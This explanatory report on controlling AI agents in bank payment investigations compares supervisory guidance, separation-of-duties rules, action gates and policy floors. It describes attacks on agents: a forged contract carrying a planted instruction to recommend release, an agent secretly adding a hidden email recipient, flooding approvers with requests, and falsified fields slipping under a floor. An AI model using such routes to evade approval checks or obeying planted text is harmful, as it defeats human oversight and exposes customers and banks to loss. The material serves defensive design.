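The guidelines are broader than SAFR. Firms must keep an inventory of their AI systems and the people accountable for each, and their risk assessments must consider how much autonomy a system has, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Basic policies are enough for low-risk uses such as proofreading emails, while lending and insurance decisions call for stricter controls. An agent that can hold a customer's payment seems closer to a lending decision than to proofreading, but each bank will have to judge that for itself. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents, so Singapore's banks will be deploying agents for some time before their supervisor has specific expectations about them.

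US guidance has less on where to require human approval. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. It does not sort actions into tiers, and the report creates no new duties.

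US bank supervisors also have guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. The 2011 version covered quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, a definition that fits a risk score well but not an agent that decides which system to query next. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks can still apply practices from the guidance to their agents, such as independent testing before use, but it does not specify which actions a person must approve.

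### The 48,000-euro payment under two schemes

The table below applies IMDA's and SAFR's criteria to the furniture maker's case, since neither sorts the steps of a payment investigation. For comparison, it also includes an ordinary payment of 4,000 euros to a regular supplier.

| Step | IMDA's triggers | SAFR's factors |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence, score the case, check the draft | Run | Run, and appear in the trace of a later action |
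| Release 4,000 euros to a regular supplier | Approval, because payments are irreversible | Auto-execute |
| Release 48,000 euros to a new payee | Approval | Escalate |
| Keep the payment on hold | Run, unless the bank counts holds as high-stakes | Observe at first, escalate as the delay grows |
| Refuse the payment | Approval, as a high-stakes decision | Escalate |
| Send a suspicious activity report | Approval | Escalate |
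| Pay before reporting a suspicion | Refused, if the bank has removed the agent's access | Deny |

Both schemes send the large payment to a person, but for different reasons. IMDA's triggers depend mostly on the kind of action, and a payment is irreversible whatever its size. SAFR's factors depend on the particular case. The large payment scores high on both money and novelty because it is eight times the furniture maker's largest usual payment and the payee is new, while the 4,000 euros would probably go through without a person's approval. A bank using IMDA's framework could get the same result by choosing the level at which agents need approval only above a set amount. But a criminal who knew that amount could split a large payment into smaller ones. SAFR's novelty factor might catch this if the bank's records of normal behaviour cover the customer as well as the agent.

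The schemes also differ on holds. A hold is easy to lift, so it passes IMDA's test of reversibility even though the furniture maker may lose its machine after a week's delay. SAFR has a separate factor for the effect on the customer, but the bank still has to make that factor grow with time, because a hold that was harmless on Monday may do serious damage by Friday even if the agent proposes nothing new.

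IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when the approver is unreachable or no approval policy exists for that action. If an agent has proposed to release a payment, denial keeps the money in the bank. But if the agent has proposed to stop a payment, denial lets the money leave, so a bank has to choose the default for each action separately.

### What the approver sees, and how a firm can check the approver

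IMDA advises firms to keep approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and to include the risk of the action or a confidence score. The reviewer can approve or reject a simple action, but it may be better to let them edit a more complex one, such as an investigation plan, before approving it. For high-risk actions, the firm can also ask for a written reason, which makes it a little harder to approve without thinking.

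A short request is easier to read but gives the approver less to check. The UK data-protection regulator expects a reviewer to look at all the available input data, so an analyst who saw only a three-line summary of the furniture maker's case might not meet that standard. To keep the request short and still provide the data, a bank could put the summary first and link to the original documents, but it would then need to know whether analysts open them. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why the agent acted. An analyst therefore can't verify the conclusion just by finding the reasoning persuasive.

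To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests that firms track how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Low override rates and fast responses are warning signs, but they do not measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose the agent is wrong in a share e of cases, the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, and the reviewer also wrongly rejects a share f of the correct proposals. The override rate r is then

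r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2 per cent. A reviewer who catches only 2 of the errors and wrongly rejects 18 correct proposals has the same rate. The bank can observe the override rate, but it needs to know the share of errors that reviewers catch. To estimate that share, it would have to give its reviewers cases with known answers or have a second team investigate a random sample from scratch.

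IMDA's advice on human oversight does not set a share of errors that an approver must catch. The published accounts of SAFR and the press reports on the MAS guidelines don't mention such a figure either. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that no single formula can show whether a checkpoint works, and that firms need evidence on where intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. MongoDB sells software to banks that automate, but the costs he cites show why the question matters to banks. According to McKinsey figures in his article, human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost of running one bank's customer-service agent, against 20 to 25 per cent for the language model. A bank that wants to cut that cost will look first at approvals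 that rarely change anything. Without a measured catch rate, it cannot tell whether those approvals are unnecessary or the approvers are missing errors.

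## What the theory of internal control and computer security says

Banks limited what their clerks could do long before they had AI agents, and computer scientists have worked since the 1960s on limiting what programs can do. Both groups assumed that some person or program would eventually make a mistake or cheat, and looked for ways to limit the damage from any one failure. Their rules help a bank decide which combinations of permissions a single agent may hold, but some depend on facts about people and ordinary programs that do not hold for language models.

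### The maker-checker rule

The maker-checker rule requires one person to enter a transaction and another to authorise it before it takes effect. Banks commonly use it to apply separation of duties. Oracle's *Maker – Checker*, a manual page for its bank payments software, describes a strict version in which another user with the right permissions must authorise every operation. Citibank's *Manual and Electronic Payment Security Best Practices* recommends at least dual control for all transactions, with approval limits and an authority matrix, a table of who may approve what.

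Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid his losses. He could hide them partly because he also ran the office that settled his trades. The Basel Committee's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft by banking supervisors from twelve countries, reported that a lack of segregation of duties had "played a major role" in significant losses at banks. The committee still lists the final version, *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), as current.

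This evidence comes from banks that had already lost money. The draft also found inattentive management in every case of major loss, so it is hard to tell how much damage better separation alone would have prevented.

A checker also needs a separate record to check against. An accounts clerk who compares an invoice with the warehouse's record of deliveries can discover that the goods never arrived. If the clerk sees only the invoice, a well-made forgery will pass. The verification agent in the furniture maker's case has the same problem because it has only the evidence file.

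### Least privilege and the two keys

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles for protecting stored information. The rule mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also shortens any investigation afterwards. If only the execution agent can release payments, the bank knows which program to examine first when a payment goes out wrongly.

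Another of the eight principles, separation of privilege, is that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people or programs can keep the keys. Saltzer and Schroeder write that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes often work this way. For a payment, the keys could be a recorded recommendation from the analysis agent and an employee's approval, and the payment system would release the money only when it had both.

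Least privilege does not provide this protection, because an agent whose task is to release payments needs permission to release them. It could then pay a criminal with nobody else involved and still satisfy least privilege.

It can also be hard to tell what a permission allows. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access a file. To answer this, the file's owner must check whether O'Hara has access today, whether he can change the rule that keeps him out, and whether he can change who controls that rule.

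The two computer scientists drew these principles from experience, because no method existed for building a large system without security flaws. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs a careful review but may still be sound.

### Clark and Wilson's rule

Most writing on computer security in the 1980s concerned keeping secrets, the US military's main interest. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that integrity matters more than secrecy to businesses managing their operations and assets. Integrity means that nobody can change the records improperly, whether by fraud or by mistake.

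Their central rule ties together a user u, a procedure p that the firm has certified as correct, and the data d on which that user may run that procedure. The computer keeps a list A of permitted combinations and allows a request only if

(u, p, d) ∈ A

A simpler access list would record only that a user may write to certain data, and the user could then write anything there. That kind of access let the hypothetical analysis agent release payments by changing a case's status. On Clark and Wilson's list, the agent would have the entry (analysis agent, save a note, case notes) and no entry for the status field. A separate procedure would change the status, and the bank could write it so that it would not run until another agent had recorded a recommendation.

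Clark and Wilson also require any procedure that takes in data from outside to turn it into a valid record or reject it. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. The firm must divide the work among users so that, for example, different people order goods, record their arrival and authorise payment. Clark and Wilson acknowledge that this division fails if those people collude. One remedy is to choose them at random, so that a dishonest clerk cannot count on having an accomplice.

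### The confused deputy

A program can do serious damage using only permissions its owner deliberately gave it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler saved statistics about its own use there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

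2. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information.

3. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging information.

4. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and let it write over the billing records.

The customer's own permissions did not cover BILL. The compiler was acting as a deputy for two parties, with some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and it could not specify which authority it was using for which file. Hardy points out that the code that wrote the debugging information had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission.

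His remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would have to supply one for the debugging file. A customer without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write debugging output there.

An execution agent has the compiler's weakness if it may release any payment at the bank and takes payment numbers from other agents. A misleading document could cause the analysis agent to pass on the wrong number, and the execution agent would use its own valid permission to release that payment. With capabilities, each approval would produce a token for one payment, so a wrong number would not release a different one. But the token would not help if the approver had relied on a forged contract, because the approval and the token would both be genuine.

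*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security software company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities. The formal theory came after Hardy's story. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities and access control are fundamentally different, and gave what they call the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks. Their proofs cover programs written in a language where each instruction has an exact meaning, so a bank cannot apply them directly to an agent that decides what to do by reading English.

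### An authority table for the 48,000-euro payment

A bank could apply these rules to the furniture maker's case by giving each agent a row in an authority table. In the table below, "yes" means the agent may take the step on its own. "Second" means it may take the step only after a different agent has recommended it, and "person" means it needs human approval. A dash means the agent may not take the step.

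| Agent | Read | Write evidence | Recommend | Route | Close | Release | Hold | Refuse | File | Change thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Customer data and outside sources | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Analysis | Evidence file | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Routing | Score and recommendation | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Verification | Evidence file and draft | – | – | – | Second | – | – | – | – | – |
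| Execution | Decision | – | – | – | – | Person | Yes, with a time limit | Person | Draft only | – |

In the original version of the example, the routing agent could close the alert, which released the money. Here the analysis agent recommends closing the alert, the verification agent must agree, and the payment stays on hold until someone approves its release. For a small payment to a regular supplier, the bank might replace "person" with "second" in the release column. The compliance officer sends any report. Only employees can change the thresholds at which the monitoring software raises an alert, and employees whose workload depends on the number of alerts should not be the ones to change them.

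Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. No agent in the table holds any of these combinations.

| Permissions held together | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Write evidence and recommend | Leave out the documents that contradict its conclusion |
| Write evidence and file | Report a customer on evidence that nobody else has examined |
| Recommend and close | End an investigation on its own opinion |
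| Route and close | Choose which cases nobody else sees |
| Recommend and release | Clear a payment and send it, with no chance to correct a mistake |
| Recommend and refuse | Judge a customer and carry out the judgement |
| Close and release | Send the money and end the inquiry together |
| Close and hold | Keep a customer's money in a case that nobody is handling |
| Change thresholds and route, close or release | Stop similar payments from raising alerts at all |

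Some combinations are more serious than others. Chernakov and colleagues' screening agent both collects the evidence and scores it. If an analyst reads the sources before anything happens, a mistake in the search wastes some of the analyst's time. An agent that could both clear and release the 48,000 euros might lose the whole sum before anyone looked.

The question about O'Hara applies here too, because the table lists only the permissions that the bank grants directly. If the payment system released any payment whose alert was closed, the verification agent could in effect release payments, despite the dash in its row. A supervisor agent would likewise hold every permission of the agents that obey it. Let P*(a) be everything that agent a can bring about without a separate decision by anyone else, including through other software. The bank then needs to ensure, for every agent a and every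 forbidden pair of permissions x and y, that

{x, y} ⊄ P*(a)

To check this, someone has to trace what each system does with each agent's output. The bank would have to repeat this whenever it connected a new system.

### When routing decides a case

An agent that routes alerts and can close cases decides which customers the bank investigates. Suppose the furniture maker's bank has 1,000 alerts, of which 50 involve real crimes. An agent escalates 60 and closes the other 940. Investigators find crimes in 40 of the 60, so the agent appears to be doing excellent work. The other 10 crimes are among the closed cases. If the bank uses the investigators' findings to improve the agent, those findings will include nothing about the 10 missed crimes, because no investigator has seen them.

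One objection is that closing a case is not final. The bank keeps the record and can reopen it, and the monitoring software will raise another alert if the suspicious activity continues. This objection is reasonable when a criminal moves money every month, but weaker for a single large payment to a front company, which may leave no later pattern to find.

Analysts have always closed most alerts, and the thresholds in ordinary software already determine which payments nobody examines. I think agents therefore leave the power largely where it was, which supports treating closure as a decision. A bank that would review a junior analyst's closures has the same reason to review an agent's. In the example above, if investigators reopened 100 of the 940 closed cases at random, they would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the 10 crimes, though they would still have to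 recognise it.

Not all routing has this effect. Sending a case to one of two equally qualified investigators decides very little, but sending it to a queue that nobody will read until next week is closer to a hold. A bank can classify a routing step by asking what will happen to the customer and the money if the agent is wrong and nobody intervenes.

### When blocking does harm

One argument for letting agents block freely is that money still in the bank is safe. Computer security offers some support for this. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse access unless a rule permits it. If such a system fails, it tends to refuse a legitimate user, who will soon complain, whereas a system that permits access by default may let an intruder in unnoticed.

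But the same paper counts denying use to an authorised user as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside releasing information and changing it. It also warns that immediately withdrawing someone's access may severely disrupt their work. In banking, a complaint may not lead to a quick correction. The furniture maker will notice that its supplier has not received the money, but if the bank is analysing a suspicion, its staff may not be allowed to explain why.

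A simple calculation shows how the balance changes with time. Let p be the probability that the payment is criminal, L the loss if the bank releases a criminal payment, and h(t) the harm to an honest customer from a hold of t days. If the hold would prevent the whole loss, it does less expected harm than an immediate release as long as

p × L > (1 − p) × h(t)

If 95 per cent of alerts are false, p is 0.05 for a typical alert. With L at 48,000 euros, the hold is justified while the harm to an honest customer stays below about 2,500 euros. A delay of a few hours will probably cost the furniture maker much less than that. If the supplier sells the cutting machine to someone else on the fourth day, and this costs the furniture maker 10,000 euros, the hold is then justified only if the bank has learned something that raises p above about 0.17.

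The calculation leaves out the harm from the crime that produced the money. It also applies only before the bank has formed a suspicion, because after that the law restricts payment whatever the expected costs. It assumes someone investigates during the hold. If the case sits in an unread queue, the delay harms the customer and the bank learns nothing from it.

Refusing the payment is harder to undo than holding it. After a six-hour hold, an analyst can find the contract for the cutting machine and release the money the same day. After a refusal, the furniture maker has to order the payment again or use another bank, and the supplier may not wait. Closing the account would do more damage, since the firm would also lose its means of paying wages and receiving customers' payments. Under the authority table, the execution agent may therefore hold a payment on its own but needs a person's approval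 to refuse one.

An open-ended hold can still be worse than a prompt refusal, because a customer who knows the bank has refused can look for another way to pay. The agent's permission to hold a payment therefore needs a time limit. When the limit expires, the case should go to a person, and the agent should not be able to renew the hold. Otherwise the agent could in effect refuse a payment by holding it repeatedly.

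### Where agents differ from clerks and ordinary programs

A bank can write "you may recommend but never release payments" in an agent's instructions, but this gives the agent a role without limiting its permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction in 1975. Many computers of the time had features that prevented accidental mistakes but could not stop a determined user, and they warned against claiming that these features provided any security. A written instruction may make a wrongful release less likely, but an agent that still has the payment tool can release the payment anyway, so software outside the model has to apply the authority table.

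That software must also be able to identify which agent is making a request. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for an entity that a computer system grants permissions to and holds accountable. If all five agents log in through one shared account, the payment system has only one principal, and the five rows of the table become one row containing every permission.

Clark and Wilson's rule about outside data works well for an amount or an account number, because a program can test whether it has the right form, but no comparable test exists for free text. Suppose the forged contract contains a statement that the supplier has already passed all checks and that reviewers should recommend release. The retrieval agent might copy it into the evidence file as a fact about the contract, and the analysis agent might then follow it as an instruction. The attacker only needs to write a plausible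 sentence, without knowing the name of a particular file as Hardy's customer had to.

The bank could reduce the risk by letting agents exchange only fixed fields, such as an amount, a country and a reason chosen from a list. This would also remove useful detail. For example, an agent that receives "contract supplied" instead of the contract's text cannot notice that the contract describes the wrong machine.

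The maker-checker rule also depends on the maker and the checker being different people. They may have different training and loyalties, and each risks dismissal if the other reports a fraud. Two agents built on the same model have the same training and may misread a document in the same way. Suppose each agent misses a share m of errors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that the misses are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The share that both agents miss is

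m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two agents each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent get past both. With a correlation of 1, 10 per cent do, so the second agent adds nothing. Experiments would have to measure the real correlation, which may differ between honest mistakes and deliberate deception. Clark and Wilson's remedy of choosing people at random would not help much if the bank were choosing among copies of one model.

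Dividing permissions still helps even when the correlation is high. If a forged contract deceives the analysis agent, that agent still cannot release the payment, because it has no tool to do so. The bank loses this protection only if the agent or person that controls the release accepts the same forgery.

### The case against more hand-offs

A sceptic could accept all of these rules and still object to dividing one payment among five agents. Each hand-off takes time and may lose information, as when an agent reduces a contract to a two-line summary. Each checker with the power to stop a payment will also stop some honest ones. If three checkers each wrongly stop 2 per cent of honest payments, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will stop almost 6 per cent. If the checkers are copies of one model, they will tend to stop the same honest payments and miss the same criminal ones,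 so the bank pays for three checks that together catch little more than one would.

The older literature supports part of this objection. Saltzer and Schroeder's first principle is to keep a protection mechanism as small and simple as possible, because people have to inspect it for flaws that normal use does not reveal. At Tymshare, the rule for opening a file grew until it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". According to Hardy, each new exception created security problems in previously safe programs, and each new restriction broke working programs. A bank that adds an agent after every incident could end up with a workflow that nobody fully understands.

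The objection is strongest against adding more agents to read the same file and weaker against removing permissions. Leaving the payment tool out of the analysis agent's list of operations adds no review, and it limits the damage from every kind of mistake that agent might make. For a payment of 4,000 euros to a regular supplier, the bank could probably drop the verification agent and lose little, provided the analysis agent still could not release the money itself.

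The value of another check on the 48,000 euros depends on whether the checker has information that the agents did not supply. An employee who reads the evidence file again may repeat the agents' mistake, but one who calls the cutting-machine company on a number from an independent source might discover that it has never heard of the furniture maker.

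## Limits enforced outside the model, and what they guarantee

An authority table restrains an agent only if software outside the model applies it to every action. This software, called an action gate, checks each action an agent proposes and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. SAFR's check is one design. Some of the guarantees researchers have proved for gates hold whatever the model proposes. But they depend on certain conditions, often that the gate receives true data, and in a compliance workflow much of that data comes from other agents.

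### How an action gate works

In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill describe a gate they built that runs on a separate computer from the agent. If the furniture maker's bank used it, the release of the 48,000 euros would go through these steps.

1. The execution agent proposes an action in a fixed form: release a payment, with the payment number, the amount and the receiving account. It may add an explanation in ordinary language, but the gate ignores the explanation when it decides.

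2. The gate looks the action up in a closed list, which defines the fields each action may have. It denies a proposal with an unknown field. A proposal may contain only one amount, so an agent cannot slip in a second. An action missing from the list always goes to a person, though a stricter bank could have the gate refuse it.

3. The gate checks the proposal against written policy. A new recipient or an amount above a threshold triggers a request for approval. The gate also counts actions together. By default, it requires a fresh approval once a user's agents have made five changes or spent 200 dollars within ten minutes, which makes it harder to split a large payment into small ones.

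4. If policy allows the action, the gate carries it out. If policy forbids the action, nothing happens. If policy requires approval, the gate stores the proposal and contacts the approver.

The gate holds the password to the payment system, and the agent has only a token for submitting proposals. This separation matters because the gate controls only the actions that pass through it. If the agent could release payments by changing a case's status, it could bypass the gate without breaking any of the gate's rules.

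The checks take little time. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, the gate typically took 3.5 milliseconds to process a proposal that needed approval, not counting network delays or the time a person takes to decide.

### Tying an approval to one exact action

An employee's approval is worth little if the agent can change the action afterwards. European rules for online payments address a similar problem. The code that confirms a payment must be linked to the amount and payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents.

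The gate writes the proposed action in a standard form Δ and computes a digest h = H(Δ), a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any detail of the action changes. It then builds a card from Δ and shows it on the approver's phone, and the phone signs a message containing h. After the approval, the gate runs the stored action Δ. If the agent resubmits the request as a different action Δ′, the gate runs it only if

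H(Δ′) = h

An approval to pay the cutting-machine company therefore cannot release the same sum to another account.

Each approval also expires and works only once. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, has a similar rule that an attempt uses up the approval even if the tool fails. If the payment system crashed halfway through a transfer, someone at the bank would have to approve it again, which is inconvenient but prevents an automatic retry from paying the supplier twice on one approval.

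The agent that proposes an action must not be able to approve it. In some systems, the agent asks for approval in a chat and accepts a "yes" from the same chat, so anyone who can write there can approve the action, including another agent. In the system built by Kodathala and colleagues, the gate sends the approval card directly to the approver's phone, and the phone sends the signature directly back to the gate.

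The gate runs only actions that someone has approved, so if nobody answers a request, the action does not run. A bank could have the gate pass an unanswered request to a second named approver before the delay to a held payment does serious damage. If an agent needed approval to hold a payment, the payment would go out when nobody answered, which is another reason to allow short holds without approval.

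Many agent frameworks lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten and could measure whether an approval was tied to the action in eight. In four of those, other software could change the action between approval and execution. They tested seven frameworks for a limit on how many approval requests an agent could make, and none had one. A bank that turns on a framework's built-in approval step may therefore get a pause for approval without any assurance that the approved action is the one carried out.

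#### What the proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Tamarin proved that no approval can lead to more than one execution. It also proved that an action runs only if the person approved that exact action, but this second result depends on three assumptions. The person must decide from the gate's part of the card rather than the agent's explanation, only the real owner may register the first phone, and the page that displays the card must not be compromised. When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found an attack.

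The first assumption concerns human behaviour, but the study used simulated people and 15 language models instead of human approvers. In one test, the user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description of it, but refused it when shown the gate's card, which named both recipients. Across all the attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30 to 98 per cent. It also led them to refuse 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Asking for approval on a second device had no measurable benefit over having trusted software display the card on the agent's own computer, so most of the gain came from having the gate, rather than the agent, describe the action.

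The gate limits each user to three open requests and locks an agent out after three refusals, but sending many requests still worked against the simulated people in 45 to 60 per cent of trials. A bank might have to loosen those limits, because a compliance analyst normally has far more than three cases waiting.

An accurate card shows what will happen but not whether it should, so it doesn't protect against a forged contract. A capability for a single payment doesn't either.

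### The policy floor

A gate can also control routing, but this requires a different rule, because an agent that wrongly closes a case never asks anyone for approval. A policy floor is the lowest level of escalation that written policy permits for a case, whatever the model proposes. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, *Algorithms*, July 2026) defines such a floor precisely and tests it on employee onboarding, in which a company gives new staff their accounts and access to data.

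Their system has three levels of escalation in a fixed order:

1. standard
2. enhanced, which adds controls but no human approval
3. human approval required

Let e be a case, π(e) the level the model proposes and r(e) the floor, which ordinary software computes from fields in the case record. A fallback rule D(e), which uses no language model, supplies a level when the model's answer is unusable, for example because it is not on the list or gives no reason. The level that the system carries out is

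g(e) = max(π(e), r(e)) if the model's answer is valid

g(e) = D(e) if it is not

The software computes the fallback from the same policy as the floor, so D(e) ≥ r(e). Under-escalation is then impossible in either case. With a valid answer, the higher of two levels cannot be below one of them. With an invalid answer, the fallback already meets the floor. So for every case

g(e) ≥ r(e)

The model may choose a level above the floor set by policy, but a proposal below it has no effect, regardless of how good the model is. If several policies apply to one case, the strictest sets the floor.

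The company's policy requires human approval when a new employee has high data access and is a manager, an executive or a contractor. Either high access or contractor status alone sets the minimum at "enhanced". Everyone else starts at "standard".

Pacella and colleagues give the example of a new supervisor who is a contractor with high data access. The policy sets a minimum of level 3, but the model proposes level 2. The system applies the higher level, withholds the sensitive access rights until a person approves them, and logs that it raised the level.

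#### What happened without the floor

The test used 166 synthetic profiles from a contact-centre company, which confirmed that they resembled its real recruits. Policy required human approval for 43 of them. Pacella and colleagues ran two small models, Qwen2.5 (7.6 billion parameters) and llama3.1 (8 billion), on a local computer and tested each with and without the floor.

| Configuration | Cases escalated to a person, of the 43 that needed it | Cases escalated to a person unnecessarily |
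|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 | 0 |
| llama3.1 alone | 43 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor | 43 | 0 |
| llama3.1 with the floor | 43 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 identified the risk but placed all 43 sensitive cases at "enhanced". For one of them, it wrote that the person's role, seniority and data access made the case risky, but that "enhanced" would add controls without further human approval. Its decisions on human approval were still right for 74 per cent of all profiles, because most new staff did not need approval. A bank that looked only at overall accuracy could miss that the model was wrong on every sensitive case.

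llama3.1 made the opposite mistake. It proposed human approval for 41 of the 43, and the fallback rule caught the other two after the model gave invalid answers. The floor did not correct its unnecessary escalations, since the rule only ever raises a level. The small fall from ten to eight came from variation between runs.

The perfect scores with the floor confirm that the software worked, but they are not independent evidence of good decisions. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that full marks were certain in advance because they derived the floor and the correct answers from the same policy. The informative result is how the models behaved without the floor, though it should be interpreted with care. The researchers told the models to prefer cautious choices for high data access but never gave them the company's rule. Models given the rule might have followed it more often.

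Other evidence also suggests that the threshold for asking a person depends on the model. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) compared several model families on recorded human decisions in five areas, including loan approval, and found marked differences in when the models acted alone and when they escalated. A bank that switched to a newer model could therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its analysts. A minimum escalation requirement enforced outside the model would stay the same.

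Pacella and colleagues concede that the company doesn't need a model for this one decision, because a simple rule gets every case right. They argue that firms are already giving such decisions to agents, and that a model can still be useful for choices that policy leaves open. In a bank, for example, a model could escalate a payment that satisfies every written rule but looks wrong. The test could not measure this benefit, because it counted every escalation to a person beyond what the policy required as an error.

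#### Where a floor fits in banking

Pacella and colleagues suggest due diligence on bank customers as another use, though they have not tested it. The levels would be "simplified", "standard" and "enhanced", and a politically exposed person, meaning someone who holds a prominent public office, could never be placed below "enhanced".

A floor needs options that can be ranked from less to more cautious, such as levels of due diligence or review. Releasing, holding and refusing a payment cannot be ranked this way, because a long hold can do more harm than a prompt refusal. The furniture maker's bank could use a floor to decide who reviews the payment, but it would need other limits on how long it may hold the money.

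### How a false field defeats the floor

The guarantee covers one decision, and only if the fields and the policy are correct. Pacella and colleagues say it does not cover corrupted input, policy mistakes, errors in extracting data from documents, prompt injection in free text, or misuse of tools after the decision. The fields in their test came from structured records, but in a compliance workflow an agent may fill them in after reading documents.

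Suppose an upstream agent reads the contractor's application and records the data access as "medium" instead of "high". The policy still sets the floor at level 2 because the applicant is a contractor. The model proposes level 2, so the system computes max(2, 2) = 2 and nobody has to approve the access. The log contains no correction because the proposed level already met the floor.

Let e′ be the case with the false field. The system still satisfies g(e′) ≥ r(e′), as proved. But the company needs g(e′) ≥ r(e), where e is the true case, and the proof does not guarantee that. A missing field would have been safer, because the system checks that a record is complete before making any decision.

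The same thing could happen with the 48,000-euro payment. Suppose the bank requires human approval when a payment is above 10,000 euros and the payee is new, and agreement between two agents when only one of those conditions is true. The retrieval agent confuses the payee with a regular supplier of a similar name and records the payee as known. The minimum requirement drops to agreement between two agents, both of which read the same evidence file, and the payment goes out without a person seeing it.

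The bank can prevent this particular failure by not letting an agent fill in the field. Ordinary software can take the amount from the payment order and search the account's history for the receiving account number. Other facts have no such source, for example whether a contract explains a payment or a news story concerns the right person. For those, the bank could compute two floors, one from its own records, r₁, and one from what the agents report, r₂, and apply

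g(e) = max(π(e), r₁(e), r₂(e))

An agent's report could then raise the level of review but never lower it below r₁. Pacella and colleagues did not test this arrangement, though it follows from their rule of applying the strictest policy. However, the furniture maker's payment would still go to human review despite the genuine contract, so the bank's analysts would see more legitimate payments.

### When the policy itself is wrong

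A limit enforced outside the model applies a mistaken policy as reliably as a correct one. Someone has to turn legal text into rules a computer can check, and a bank may want a language model to help. Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) tried this in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* on 87 enforcement cases from Taiwan's financial regulator. A language model translated the laws and the facts of each case into logical conditions, and a program called a solver checked whether those conditions could all be true together. The generated code was correct 86.2 per cent of the time, which is far too low for a limit that nobody reviews.

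Their method of checking the rules could still be useful to a bank. In one case, an insurer's capital had fallen to 111 per cent of its measured risk, and the regulator had penalised it for submitting a recovery plan without carrying it out. To check the translation, the system added the assumption that the insurer deserved no penalty, and the solver correctly found that this contradicted the law and the facts. If it had found no contradiction, the translation would have been faulty and the system would have tried again.

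A bank could test its floor in the same way against old cases that its staff should have escalated. This would catch a rule that misses a known kind of case, but it would help less with a kind of crime the bank has never detected.

### Keeping untrusted text away from agents that can act

Prompt injection can affect both the fields an agent writes and the actions it proposes. Training a model to ignore injected instructions reduces the risk but guarantees nothing. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that the model will sometimes be fooled. Once an agent has read untrusted input, they argue, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They describe six agent designs that follow this principle.

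| Design | How it works | What a hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little, because results never return to the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a simple answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
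| Two models | One model plans and uses tools without reading untrusted text; the other reads it and has no tools | Falsify the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that uses the tools and sends untrusted text to a model without any | Falsify the values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

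Screening job applicants, one of their examples, resembles reviewing compliance files. A separate model reads each CV and reduces it to fixed fields, such as years of experience. A dishonest candidate can still exaggerate their own experience but cannot use the CV to discredit other candidates. With the same design, a forged contract could misrepresent the furniture maker's payment but could not affect any other customer's case.

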